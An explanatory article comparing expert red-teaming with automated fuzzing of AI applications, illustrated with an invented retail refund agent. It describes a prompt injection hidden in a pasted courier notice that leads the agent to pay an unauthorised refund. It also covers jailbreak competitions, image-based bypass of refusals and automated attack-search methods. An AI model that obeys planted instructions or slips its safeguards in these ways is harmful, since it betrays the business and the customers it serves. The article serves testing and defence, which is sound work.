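# Expert red-teaming and simulation-based fuzzing of AI applications: what each covers and what each costs

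## The two ways of testing an AI application

Expert red-teaming and simulation-based fuzzing are two ways to find failures in products that run on language models. In expert red-teaming, skilled people write inputs by hand to make the product fail. In simulation-based fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of test conversations and records the ones where the product breaks a stated condition. The program may search for attacks and improve them over many rounds, or simulate a population of ordinary customers, students or patients.

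These tests target an AI application, a deployed product that combines a language model with instructions, tools, data and filters, but testers often test only the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes most AI red-teaming for concentrating on flaws in the model and neglecting the interactions between models, users and their surroundings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should also test the components of a system that contain no AI.

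### A refund agent and its policy

An online retailer, invented for this example, has a refund agent on its website. Customers write to the agent in ordinary language, and it has tools to look up orders and issue refunds in the retailer's real systems. Its instructions contain a policy with four rules. Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery. Goods marked "final sale" do not qualify. Any refund above $200 needs a human employee's approval. The agent discloses an order only to the customer who placed it.

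This policy is the agent's specification, the written statement of what an application must and must not do. Without one, a tester can call a reply odd or unwelcome but cannot show that it is a failure. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as a description of the role and its situation, plus a list of principles, each with criteria for a clear breach, a partial violation and full adherence. For a tutor who must protect academic integrity, giving the complete solution is a clear breach, while offering hints and guiding questions is full adherence. The retailer could grade its 30-day rule in the same way, with a refund on day 41 as a clear breach and a vague promise that a refund may follow as a partial violation.

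An application can also violate its specification by withholding something it should give. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts this as a violation, just as it counts releasing something that should be withheld. For example, an agent that turns away a customer on day 12 has failed, even though the shop has paid out no money.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to the model in text that the application reads. For example, a fraudster who bought a $180 jacket three months ago might paste a courier's delivery notice into a retailer's chat, with a line hidden among the tracking details saying that the retailer has approved the case and that the refund should go out at once. The AI agent treats the line as an instruction and wrongly pays the refund.

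The agent gives the other refund to an honest customer who has never heard of the 30-day rule. She writes 41 days after delivery, with a flight leaving in an hour. The walking boots she ordered for the trip do not fit, and she begs for her money back so that she can buy another pair at the airport.

Both cases look much the same in the retailer's accounts: a refund outside the policy. A security specialist would probably try something like the courier's notice on the first morning but might never think of the boots case. Ghate and colleagues point out that users often put a specification under pressure without meaning to, and give the example of a student who has an assignment due in an hour and just wants the answer.

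### Why testing can only sample

No tester can try everything a customer might type. In AI Engineer's *Fuzzing in the GenAI Era*, Leonard Tang, whose company Haize sells automated testing, uses Llama 3 to show how many messages are possible. The model has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, which are words and word fragments. Each additional token in a message multiplies the number of possibilities by 128,000, so there are about 10<sup>51</sup> possible messages of ten tokens.

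Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the number of sensible conversations also grows rapidly with length. If a customer has only twenty meaningfully different things to say at each turn, a conversation with eight customer turns can go 20<sup>8</sup>, or 25.6 billion, ways. Ghate and colleagues call the space of user behaviour over many turns "intractably large" to sample uniformly.

Testers also have more work because they need to repeat each message. Language models usually choose each next token by a weighted random draw, so the same message can get different replies. If the hurried plea gets a refund in one run out of fifty, a tester who sends it once has a 98% chance of missing the failure, and one who sends it fifty times still has a 36% chance. For this reason, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a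 success rate from one session may not reproduce in another, and suggest repeated runs to get a usable figure.

Tang thinks randomness is a smaller problem than brittleness, where two messages that differ slightly in wording can produce wildly different behaviour. Developers can remove most of the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it take the most probable token each time. But a developer who tests an application against a fixed list of questions and reference answers learns how it handles those questions and little about how it handles similar ones. For example, the agent may refuse the plea about the boots but give way when the same customer mentions the flight first. Tang has a product to sell and offers more anecdotes than measurements, but his point about fixed lists applies to any application whose users write freely.

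### Where the methods came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators imitated attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues regard the original practice as broader than today's because red teams questioned the assumptions behind a plan before anyone had built anything, whereas AI companies mostly attack finished products.

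Fuzzing began by accident in the late 1980s, when a computer scientist was working from home over a dial-up connection during a storm. The rain put stray characters into his commands, and to his surprise they crashed basic programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested this effect systematically in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, published in a journal in 1990. They wrote a program called fuzz to generate random characters, which they fed to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and a mail program, on seven versions of Unix. On each of the six versions where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5% and 33.3% of those tested crashed or hung.

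Miller and colleagues could run such a test with little effort because they counted a program as failing only if it crashed or looped forever, and did not check whether its output was correct. Later fuzzers still detected failures automatically but chose their inputs better. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern process as a loop. Developers first instrument the program to record which parts of it run. The fuzzer then keeps a pool of starting inputs, picks the promising ones, alters them or builds new ones, runs the program on them and logs every crash, hang or other violation. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer uses the record of which parts have run to choose new inputs that might reach the rest.

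An AI application rarely crashes when it fails. When the refund agent fails on day 41, it still returns a polite message and a valid transaction. With no crash to detect, a fuzzer has to check the conversation to determine whether the agent broke a rule.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to mark the offensive answers. The question-writing model was given only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to manual testing. Only 2.3% of the model's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human adversaries, and they took this as a sign that people and programs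 concentrate on different failures.

In the same year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. For each message, the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. They produced 38,961 attacks on a wide range of topics, but about 80% of the attacks came from some 50 people. The workers were not experts in the sense used today, because Ganguli and colleagues did not know what specialist knowledge the workers had.

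### Four kinds of test

Two questions separate the methods now in use: who produces the tests, and whom do the tests imitate?

| | Imitating an attacker | Imitating an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| **A person produces the tests** | Expert red-teaming | Trials with real users |
| **A program produces the tests** | Automated attack search | Simulated-user fuzzing |

Automated attack search is a program that proposes attacks, scores the responses and improves the attacks over many rounds. Simulated-user fuzzing searches plausible user behaviour for whatever makes the application break its specification. Its simulated users are language models instructed to play a person with a given background, manner and goal. Simulation-based fuzzing refers to everything in the bottom row. A campaign is one complete automated run against one version of an application, with a fixed budget of conversations.

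The contrast in the top row is in what testers ask people to do. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes an example, a NIST pilot evaluation of seven applications submitted by five organisations. NIST told its red teamers to "break" each application's guardrails, for instance by getting a meal planner to put an allergen into a recipe. It told its field testers to plan a meal that suited their own diet and to stop when they had what they needed.

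Ordinary field sessions scored almost as high for risk as red-team sessions in NIST's example results for three applications. On a scale up to 10, where higher means more risk, the red-team sessions scored 3.52, 3.75 and 3.74 based on annotators' labels, and the field sessions scored 3.06, 3.58 and 3.56. These scores combine rule-breaking with how useful the answers were, and the pilot is too small to settle much. Still, they give a developer reason to doubt that an application that withstands attack will also behave well with honest users.

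The bottom row divides in a similar way. A program that optimises every message against the application will find inputs that break it, but Ghate and colleagues object that real users would rarely send such inputs. They therefore use the search to choose what to test next, but limit each simulated conversation to what a real person might write. This restriction makes their method poor at detecting the courier's notice but a good candidate for finding the boots.

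Expert red-teaming and simulated-user fuzzing are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ both in who does the testing, people or a program, and in whom the tester plays, attackers or honest customers. A direct comparison mixes the two differences. Suppose the retailer's experts report 12 failures and a simulated-user campaign reports 40. Those counts don't show whether the program is more productive than the people or whether honest customers have more ways of getting a forbidden refund than attackers do, in which case a patient human playing honest customers would have done just as well.

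Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a parallel with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix that comparison. A fair test of people against programs changes one thing at a time, for instance by comparing experts with automated attack search, or real users with simulated ones.

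### Judging and counting failures

Each of these methods needs a judge, which is the model, rule or person that decides whether a response is a failure. For the refund agent, a simple scripted rule can make many of these decisions by comparing each refund with the delivery date and the "final sale" mark. But only a person or a model can notice that the agent has described a stranger's order in its own words.

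The judge's verdicts determine the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack succeeds. This rate depends heavily on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 520 responses from one model under attack. The success rate was 1.9% with one judge, 7.7% with another, and 5.0% with a human annotator.

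A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make the comparison between them misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which exactly half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 76% of the successful attacks as successes but also mislabels 16% of the failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46% (half of 76 plus half of 16). On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system therefore looks weaker, although both are equally easy to attack.

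An attack success rate also needs a stated unit. If the retailer tries 100 attack scenarios ten times each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts win a refund, spread over 20 scenarios, the rate is 3% per attempt and 20% per scenario. Further attempts at each scenario can only raise the per-scenario rate, even if the agent hasn't changed. Neither rate shows how many problems the developers have to fix. If 25 of the 30 refunds came from versions of the courier's notice, those 25 count as one distinct confirmed failure, meaning a failure that someone has verified and that does not duplicate one already on record.

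Coverage is the share of a stated set of behaviours, risks or failure types that the tests have reached. If the retailer's tests touch three of the four rules in the policy, they cover 75% of the rules. Combining the four rules with four kinds of customer (calm, angry, hurried and confused) gives sixteen combinations, and the same tests may have reached only six of them, or 38%. A coverage figure can therefore only be interpreted alongside the list it was measured against. An item can also count as reached after very little testing, such as one hurried customer who asks once and gives up.

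Test questions can have a high success rate but very little variety. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of the untrained version. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variants of asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

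## Running a red-team exercise with human experts

Human testers repeat themselves too. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn in *STAR* that red-teamers drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, so a large exercise can produce many versions of one attack. An organiser can limit this with a plan that defines the scope and the assumed attacker, specifies who will test and what access and briefing they will get, and sets out how to log, reproduce, grade and retest their findings.

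OpenAI and Microsoft have published much of the practical advice. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside experts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. Neither paper tests its company's practice against alternatives.

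### Setting the scope and the assumed attacker

Microsoft's first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The team starts with the possible harms and works back to ways of causing them, because starting with its favourite attacks makes it less likely to find anything that matters. The retailer's refund agent could pay out money against the policy, disclose another customer's order or turn away a customer who is owed a refund.

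The team next decides who might cause each harm, and what that person knows and can access. Security specialists call this a threat model. OpenAI tries to give each area of testing a guiding question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the courier's notice, the risk is an unauthorised refund, to the retailer, posed by a customer with a real account who can paste any text into the chat but has never seen the agent's instructions. If the retailer assumes instead that the fraudster has a copy of those instructions, attacks will probably succeed more often, so the retailer should record which assumption it made.

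The person who causes a failure need not be an attacker. In Microsoft's threat model, the "actor" can be an ordinary user as well as a scammer. A red-team exercise can therefore cover the customer with the boots, if someone includes her in the scope.

A good scope also leaves out attacks that are unlikely to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions hidden in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. Large models can often read it but small ones may not, so testing a small model for such attacks is probably a waste of effort. The stakes also depend on the use, since a model can do far more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write fiction.

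At OpenAI, internal staff usually draw up the initial list of areas to test because they know the earlier test results and how the developers built the model. The outside experts then narrow or widen the list.

### Choosing the testers

An organiser can draw on four kinds of tester, and the main arguments for and against each are as follows.

| Form | Main reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
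| **Internal team** | Knows the product, can start early and can see confidential material | Shares the developer's assumptions and has a stake in the result |
| **Contracted subject experts** | Recognise mistakes in their own field and have more independence | Cover only the fields that someone thought to hire for |
| **Paid crowd workers** | Bring many backgrounds and can follow set assignments | Often lack specialist knowledge |
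| **Open competition or bounty** | Draws skilled strangers with attacks that the developer did not foresee | Participants choose where to spend their effort |

Ahmad and colleagues recommend using an internal team early on, when its first observations can guide outside experts, and for products that outsiders cannot see for legal or commercial reasons. Outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Microsoft's red team is in-house but only identifies risks, which the product teams then fix.

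The right experts depend on the product. OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in pictures for its image generator, DALL-E 3. The retailer would get more from a fraud investigator and someone who has spent ten years at a returns desk than from a chemist.

Payment affects what testers look for. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time, at rates based on local living wages, so that nobody had a reason to rush. Competitions usually reward successful attacks instead. Gray Swan, which hosts such contests, ranked participants in one of them by number of unique breaks and then by speed. The top five all had 924 breaks, so speed decided their order. A ranking like this encourages testers to find many breaks quickly and gives no credit for severity.

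### A large open competition

The best-documented competition of this kind tested AI agents, which are models that act through tools. Gray Swan hosted it, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, contributed to the method of analysis. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model.

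*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design of a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The contest had 41 scenarios, including four in a pilot round that the main results exclude. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing email, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer screen. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and marked one place, such as a product review or a comment in a file, where the participant could insert text. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

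The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant to stop people from favouring a well-known target. Participants could try an attack repeatedly and submit it for judging when they were satisfied. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission.

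The choice of unit, attempts or scenarios, matters just as much for single models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. Newer models have since replaced both.

Three design features limit what a developer can conclude from these rates. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would first have to find out. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so the contest tested models more than finished applications. However, participants had only one turn to attack and could not build up an attack over several turns. Dziemian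 and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

Although entry was open, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A small group also dominated the crowd exercise by Ganguli and colleagues. Some of the successful attacks were near-copies of each other. In one group of 63, the same person used almost identical text to break 9 models in 21 scenarios. The total of 8,648 successes excludes exact duplicates but includes near-copies, so it is much higher than the number of distinct failures.

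The collected attacks can still be useful to other developers, especially attacks that worked on a strong model. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests with attacks collected from weak models may therefore learn little from a good result.

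An earlier contest was larger. Gal, Hendrycks and colleagues report 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios and more than 60,000 policy violations, including illicit financial actions. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people took part between 8 March and 6 April 2025.

### Deciding what access to give

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: an early model without safety measures, a model with some of them, a nearly finished system with safeguards both in the model and around it, and the live product. Testing an early model shows what it can do without safeguards, but the findings may be obsolete by the time the product is ready. The live product is the most realistic target, but real users have already encountered its failures.

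A retailer that buys its model from another company can do little about the early stages. Its best target is a complete copy of the refund agent, with the real instructions, tools and filters but invented customers and orders, so a successful attack moves no money and reveals no real person's address.

The interface also affects how experts test. Testers can send messages from a script through a programming interface, while the customer's own chat window lets them test the application more as customers use it. OpenAI has also used platforms that show several replies to one message side by side, which makes it easier to notice when an application refuses a request in one run and grants it in the next.

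### Writing the briefing

According to Ahmad and colleagues, a briefing may describe the product, its known limits and its safeguards, and explain how to use the interface, which risks have priority and how to record results. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, and fixed areas and threat models when it wants structured results.

The wording of the instructions given to testers can change the outcome of a red-team exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found 13 ways in which the instructions differed. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

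Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment with five real briefings written for people. They rewrote each briefing for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, for example, the broadest version named only the area, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific means of causing it. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers used them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks from the broadest and narrowest versions succeeded more often than those from the middle ones. Attacks also succeeded more often when the briefing included examples, and less often when it defined the harm.

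The attackers were language models, so the experiment does not show that people respond the same way. The results for examples and definitions are also weaker than those for the level of detail, because Feffer and colleagues varied the level of detail themselves, while the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differ in other ways. The retailer could still test the idea cheaply by telling some testers to get any forbidden refund and others to get one for a "final sale" coat.

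#### Structured assignments in STAR

STAR, a method from Google DeepMind, replaces the single briefing with a different assignment for each conversation. A program fills in a template with up to five elements: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester picks before starting, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. For the refund agent, the assignment might be to use gentle pressure to get it to break the 30-day rule, posing as a customer asking for advice about an exchange, with footwear as the topic.

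In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, averaging about 16 turns each. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the assigned rule, and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group usually judged it.

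Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR's coverage with that of two earlier exercises that gave participants more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. They sorted conversations from all three into 20 clusters by topic. STAR's conversations concentrated on the intended subjects, mainly gender stereotypes, racism and medicine. The freer exercises had their own clusters, such as malicious requests at Anthropic and passwords and personal data at DEF CON. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not produce broader coverage than structured ones. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they compared existing datasets largely by eye and did not test the two kinds of instructions side by side.

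The evidence on who should judge is firmer. Judges from the targeted group found a violation in 50% of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For both rules together, judges from the targeted group found violations in 45% of cases, but the paper gives two rates for the other judges, 30% and 39%, so the size of the overall gap is uncertain. People were not significantly better at provoking abuse of their own group than of another.

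Random assignments also let the team look for patterns afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues found that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that separate tests for race and gender would have missed. This analysis needs enough conversations for every combination. If the retailer crosses its four rules with four kinds of customer and three levels of pressure, it has 48 combinations, so even ten conversations for each would total 480.

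Testers can keep only a limited number of instructions in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that tightly constrained assignments may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. They suggest that experts treat the assignments as starting points.

### Running and logging the sessions

Experts usually don't need elaborate methods. In Microsoft's second lesson, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple handmade techniques often work as well as advanced mathematics on a model's internals, which most commercial products keep hidden anyway. One image-reading model usually refused illegal requests made in text but often complied when the testers put the same requests in a picture.

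OpenAI asks each tester to record either the full conversation or the message and reply, along with the type of risk, its severity, and the reasons for that rating. For an application, the log should also include the application's exact version and every tool call. The refund agent might tell a customer it has refused a refund while its payment tool sends the money, and the chat transcript alone would not show this.

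Testers should log their unsuccessful attempts as well as their successful ones. Without those records, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether an area without findings was tested 200 times or not at all.

Some sessions are unpleasant because testers may read large amounts of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that teams need procedures for stepping away and support for their mental health. STAR's task design included rest and the right to opt out.

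### Reproducing and grading the findings

An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, they report only that at least half of the attacks succeeded again.

One failed rerun is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a finding. If an attack on the refund agent works one time in five, ten reruns will all fail about 11% of the time. It is better to rerun each attack a fixed number of times and report the result as, for example, 4 refunds in 20 runs. CAISI drew a similar lesson from earlier experiments on hijacking agents and also suggests looking at each task separately. Suppose the retailer runs the same number of tests on each of its four rules, and the agent breaks the "final sale" rule in 20% of the tests of that rule but never breaks the others. The overall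 failure rate is only 5%, which hides a serious weakness in how the agent handles final sales.

Repeating a prompt matters even more when no single output is clearly wrong. One picture of a female secretary, for example, does not prove that an image generator has a gender bias. To check for that bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts describing a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

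Someone then has to decide how serious each finding is. Microsoft's team uses language models to judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but relies on experts for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity. Judges in STAR also disagreed with each other, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some judges blamed the tester rather than the model when the tester had used a trick to get the harmful reply.

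Severity also depends on how easily a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. On that view, the refund for the boots could deserve a higher grade than the courier's notice, even though it looks more innocent, because any hurried customer could trigger it.

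### Reporting and retesting

A red-team report should let readers judge what the exercise could have found. Ahmad and colleagues suggest disclosing which versions the team tested and when, the areas it covered, and the testers' backgrounds. Feffer and colleagues say the report should also include the testers' instructions, and they call the results "uninterpretable" without them.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed how red-teaming is practiced and found no settled meaning for the term. They argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", and offer a list of questions for people planning an exercise. A statement that experts have red-teamed the refund agent is not very useful unless it includes whether they tried to obtain another customer's order.

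After the repairs, the team tests again. Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can create new risks. For example, if the retailer stopped the courier's notice by making its agent ignore every message with tracking details, the agent would also ignore customers who paste in a genuine notice to prove when their parcel arrived. A retest should therefore include the original attack, new variants of it and ordinary requests the repair might have affected. OpenAI turns findings into automated tests, which can run again after every update.

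Microsoft's last lesson is that this work never ends. Its team sees the goal as making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce a given reply.

### What experts contribute

Experts can tell when an answer in their field is wrong. OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments and advise on laboratory safety. A program can generate thousands of questions on these topics, but an expert still has to notice when a step in the answer would ruin the experiment or injure the person doing it.

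Expert red-teamers also test parts of the application outside the conversation. While examining a video-processing application, Microsoft's team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made file that exploited it to reach the company's internal systems. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. The weakness didn't involve the language model, so a generator that only sends chat messages and reads replies could not have found it.

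Experts can recognise a harm that nobody had written down. When OpenAI's red-teamers tested GPT-4o's speech feature, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A program that checks replies against a list of forbidden content would miss this unless someone had already thought to forbid it. Microsoft's third lesson distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks in the same way, since benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that measure known harms.

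Sometimes the experts have to work out what counts as a failure. Microsoft's team held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm. No simple rule separates a good answer from a dangerous one in these cases, so the team began working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and the harm each could do.

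The companies behind these cases chose which successes to publish, so the cases do not show how often experts make such discoveries. Microsoft's team had too many products to test by hand, so it supplements its human testers with PyRIT, an open-source tool it built to generate and score attacks. The team's fourth lesson is that automation helps cover more of the risks.

### What expert teams tend to miss

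Expert teams can easily miss problems that ordinary users encounter. Weidinger and colleagues compared the three red-team exercises with conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's and 0.5% or less of those from the other two exercises. Another 13% of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about software and images, which included almost none from the three exercises. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, since STAR's testers could not upload files, and conversations on the same topic don't necessarily involve the same failure. Still, testers who try to elicit hateful or criminal content are unlikely to discover that an application gives bad advice about a laptop.

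Small teams are also unlikely to find rare, random failures. Suppose the refund agent mixes up two customers' orders in one conversation out of 1,000, regardless of what the customer says. A team that holds 300 conversations has a 74% chance of never seeing this failure, and more skilled testers would be no more likely to see it.

A red team also leaves gaps in coverage when it lacks speakers of a language or members of a group. STAR tested only in English, and its organisers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned, so fewer attacks targeted those groups. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for languages with less training data, and add that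 what counts as harmful varies between cultures. A retailer with many Tagalog-speaking customers would need testers who speak Tagalog.

Finally, testers seldom look for problems outside their instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that the instructions limit the harms an exercise can reveal, so the organiser decides much of what it covers before the first session. If the retailer's briefing mentions only forbidden refunds, its experts may spend two weeks getting the agent to grant them and never check whether it pays the customer who writes on day 12.

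## Automated search for attacks

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an automated system that one operator used to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The operator stated the goals in ordinary language, and the system chose the attacks, ran them and scored the replies. The reported success rate was 85%, but Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about newer models.

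### The search loop

Speed alone does not make a search. A search uses the results of one round to decide what to try in the next, and most systems repeat the same steps:

1. Propose a batch of candidate attacks, at first from examples or from a description of the goal.
2. Run each candidate against the application.
3. Score the responses with a judge.
4. Select the best candidates.
5. Update, either by writing new candidates based on the selected ones or by training the attacking model to write more like them.

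The program stops when it has used up its budget or when further rounds find nothing new. For the refund agent, the first batch might contain thirty ways of asking for a refund on a jacket that arrived three months ago. The agent immediately refuses twenty-eight of them but does not immediately refuse the other two, so the program bases its second batch on those two.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacking model benefits from seeing the results of its earlier attempts. They gave the model a fixed number of queries to a target. In one condition it made independent attempts, and in the other it saw each result before writing the next attempt. With feedback, the model broke the target in more scenarios for the same number of queries, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. The model had no special training, so the gain came from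 seeing the results.

### Why the score needs more than pass and fail

With a pass/fail score, a search learns almost nothing until something succeeds. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, set out the calculation behind a common training method, in which the attacking model writes a group of attacks on the same goal and each one earns a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The program then computes an "advantage" for each attack:

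*A* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one attack in a group of eight succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attack has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and training favors none of them. When each attack has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail in 92% of groups.

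A graded score gives the search something to climb before the first success. The retailer could use a scale like this one, with the chat and the tool log as evidence:

| Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores or rejects the attempt |
| 1 | Accepts the false claim |
| 2 | Agrees to the forbidden action |
| 3 | Attempts the action, but another check stops it |
| 4 | Completes the action |

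Eight failed attacks might now score 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1, and the program can build on the one that scored 2.

Developers who own the model can get more detailed feedback. The attacker built by Wallace and colleagues often receives the probability that the target assigned to each token. If a change of wording raises the probability of a forbidden tool call from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the attacker can detect the improvement even though the call has not yet happened. A retailer that rents its model from another company may have only replies and tool calls to work with.

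A search can also get stuck on near misses. If the retailer's payment system blocks every refund above $200 that lacks an employee's approval, attacks on that rule may reach a score of 3 but never a 4, however the program rewords them. The retailer should therefore use the whole scale to guide the search but count only the 4s as failures.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search maintains a population of attacks, alters them and keeps the variants that score best. Traditional fuzzers often altered characters at random, which turns a customer's message into nonsense. A language model can instead reword the message without changing its meaning.

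Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a language model to write starting prompts for six kinds of failure, such as leaking data and misusing tools. In each round, it changed a prompt's words, sentence structure or context, or strengthened the attack directly. The program kept prompts that scored higher or added variety, and discarded near-repeats. It found 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, compared with 18 for fixed templates and 23 for an earlier automated method under the same budget. These results come from one open model, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform against a finished application with its own filters and tools.

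Using more model calls does not always produce more successful attacks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *AutoRedTeamer*, using a standard list of harmful requests. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a single attack, used about 26 model calls per test case against Llama 3.1 70B. TAP, which branches into many revisions and prunes the weak ones, used 762. Both succeeded on 60% of the cases. The paper's own method, also called AutoRedTeamer, records which combinations of known attacks have worked before and picks from them. It succeeded on 82% with 14 calls per case, plus 82 calls of preparation. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest of the four targets, it succeeded on 28% and the other two on 5% or less. These models are old now, but the comparison shows how much a search can reduce its model calls by reusing earlier results.

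### Training a model to attack

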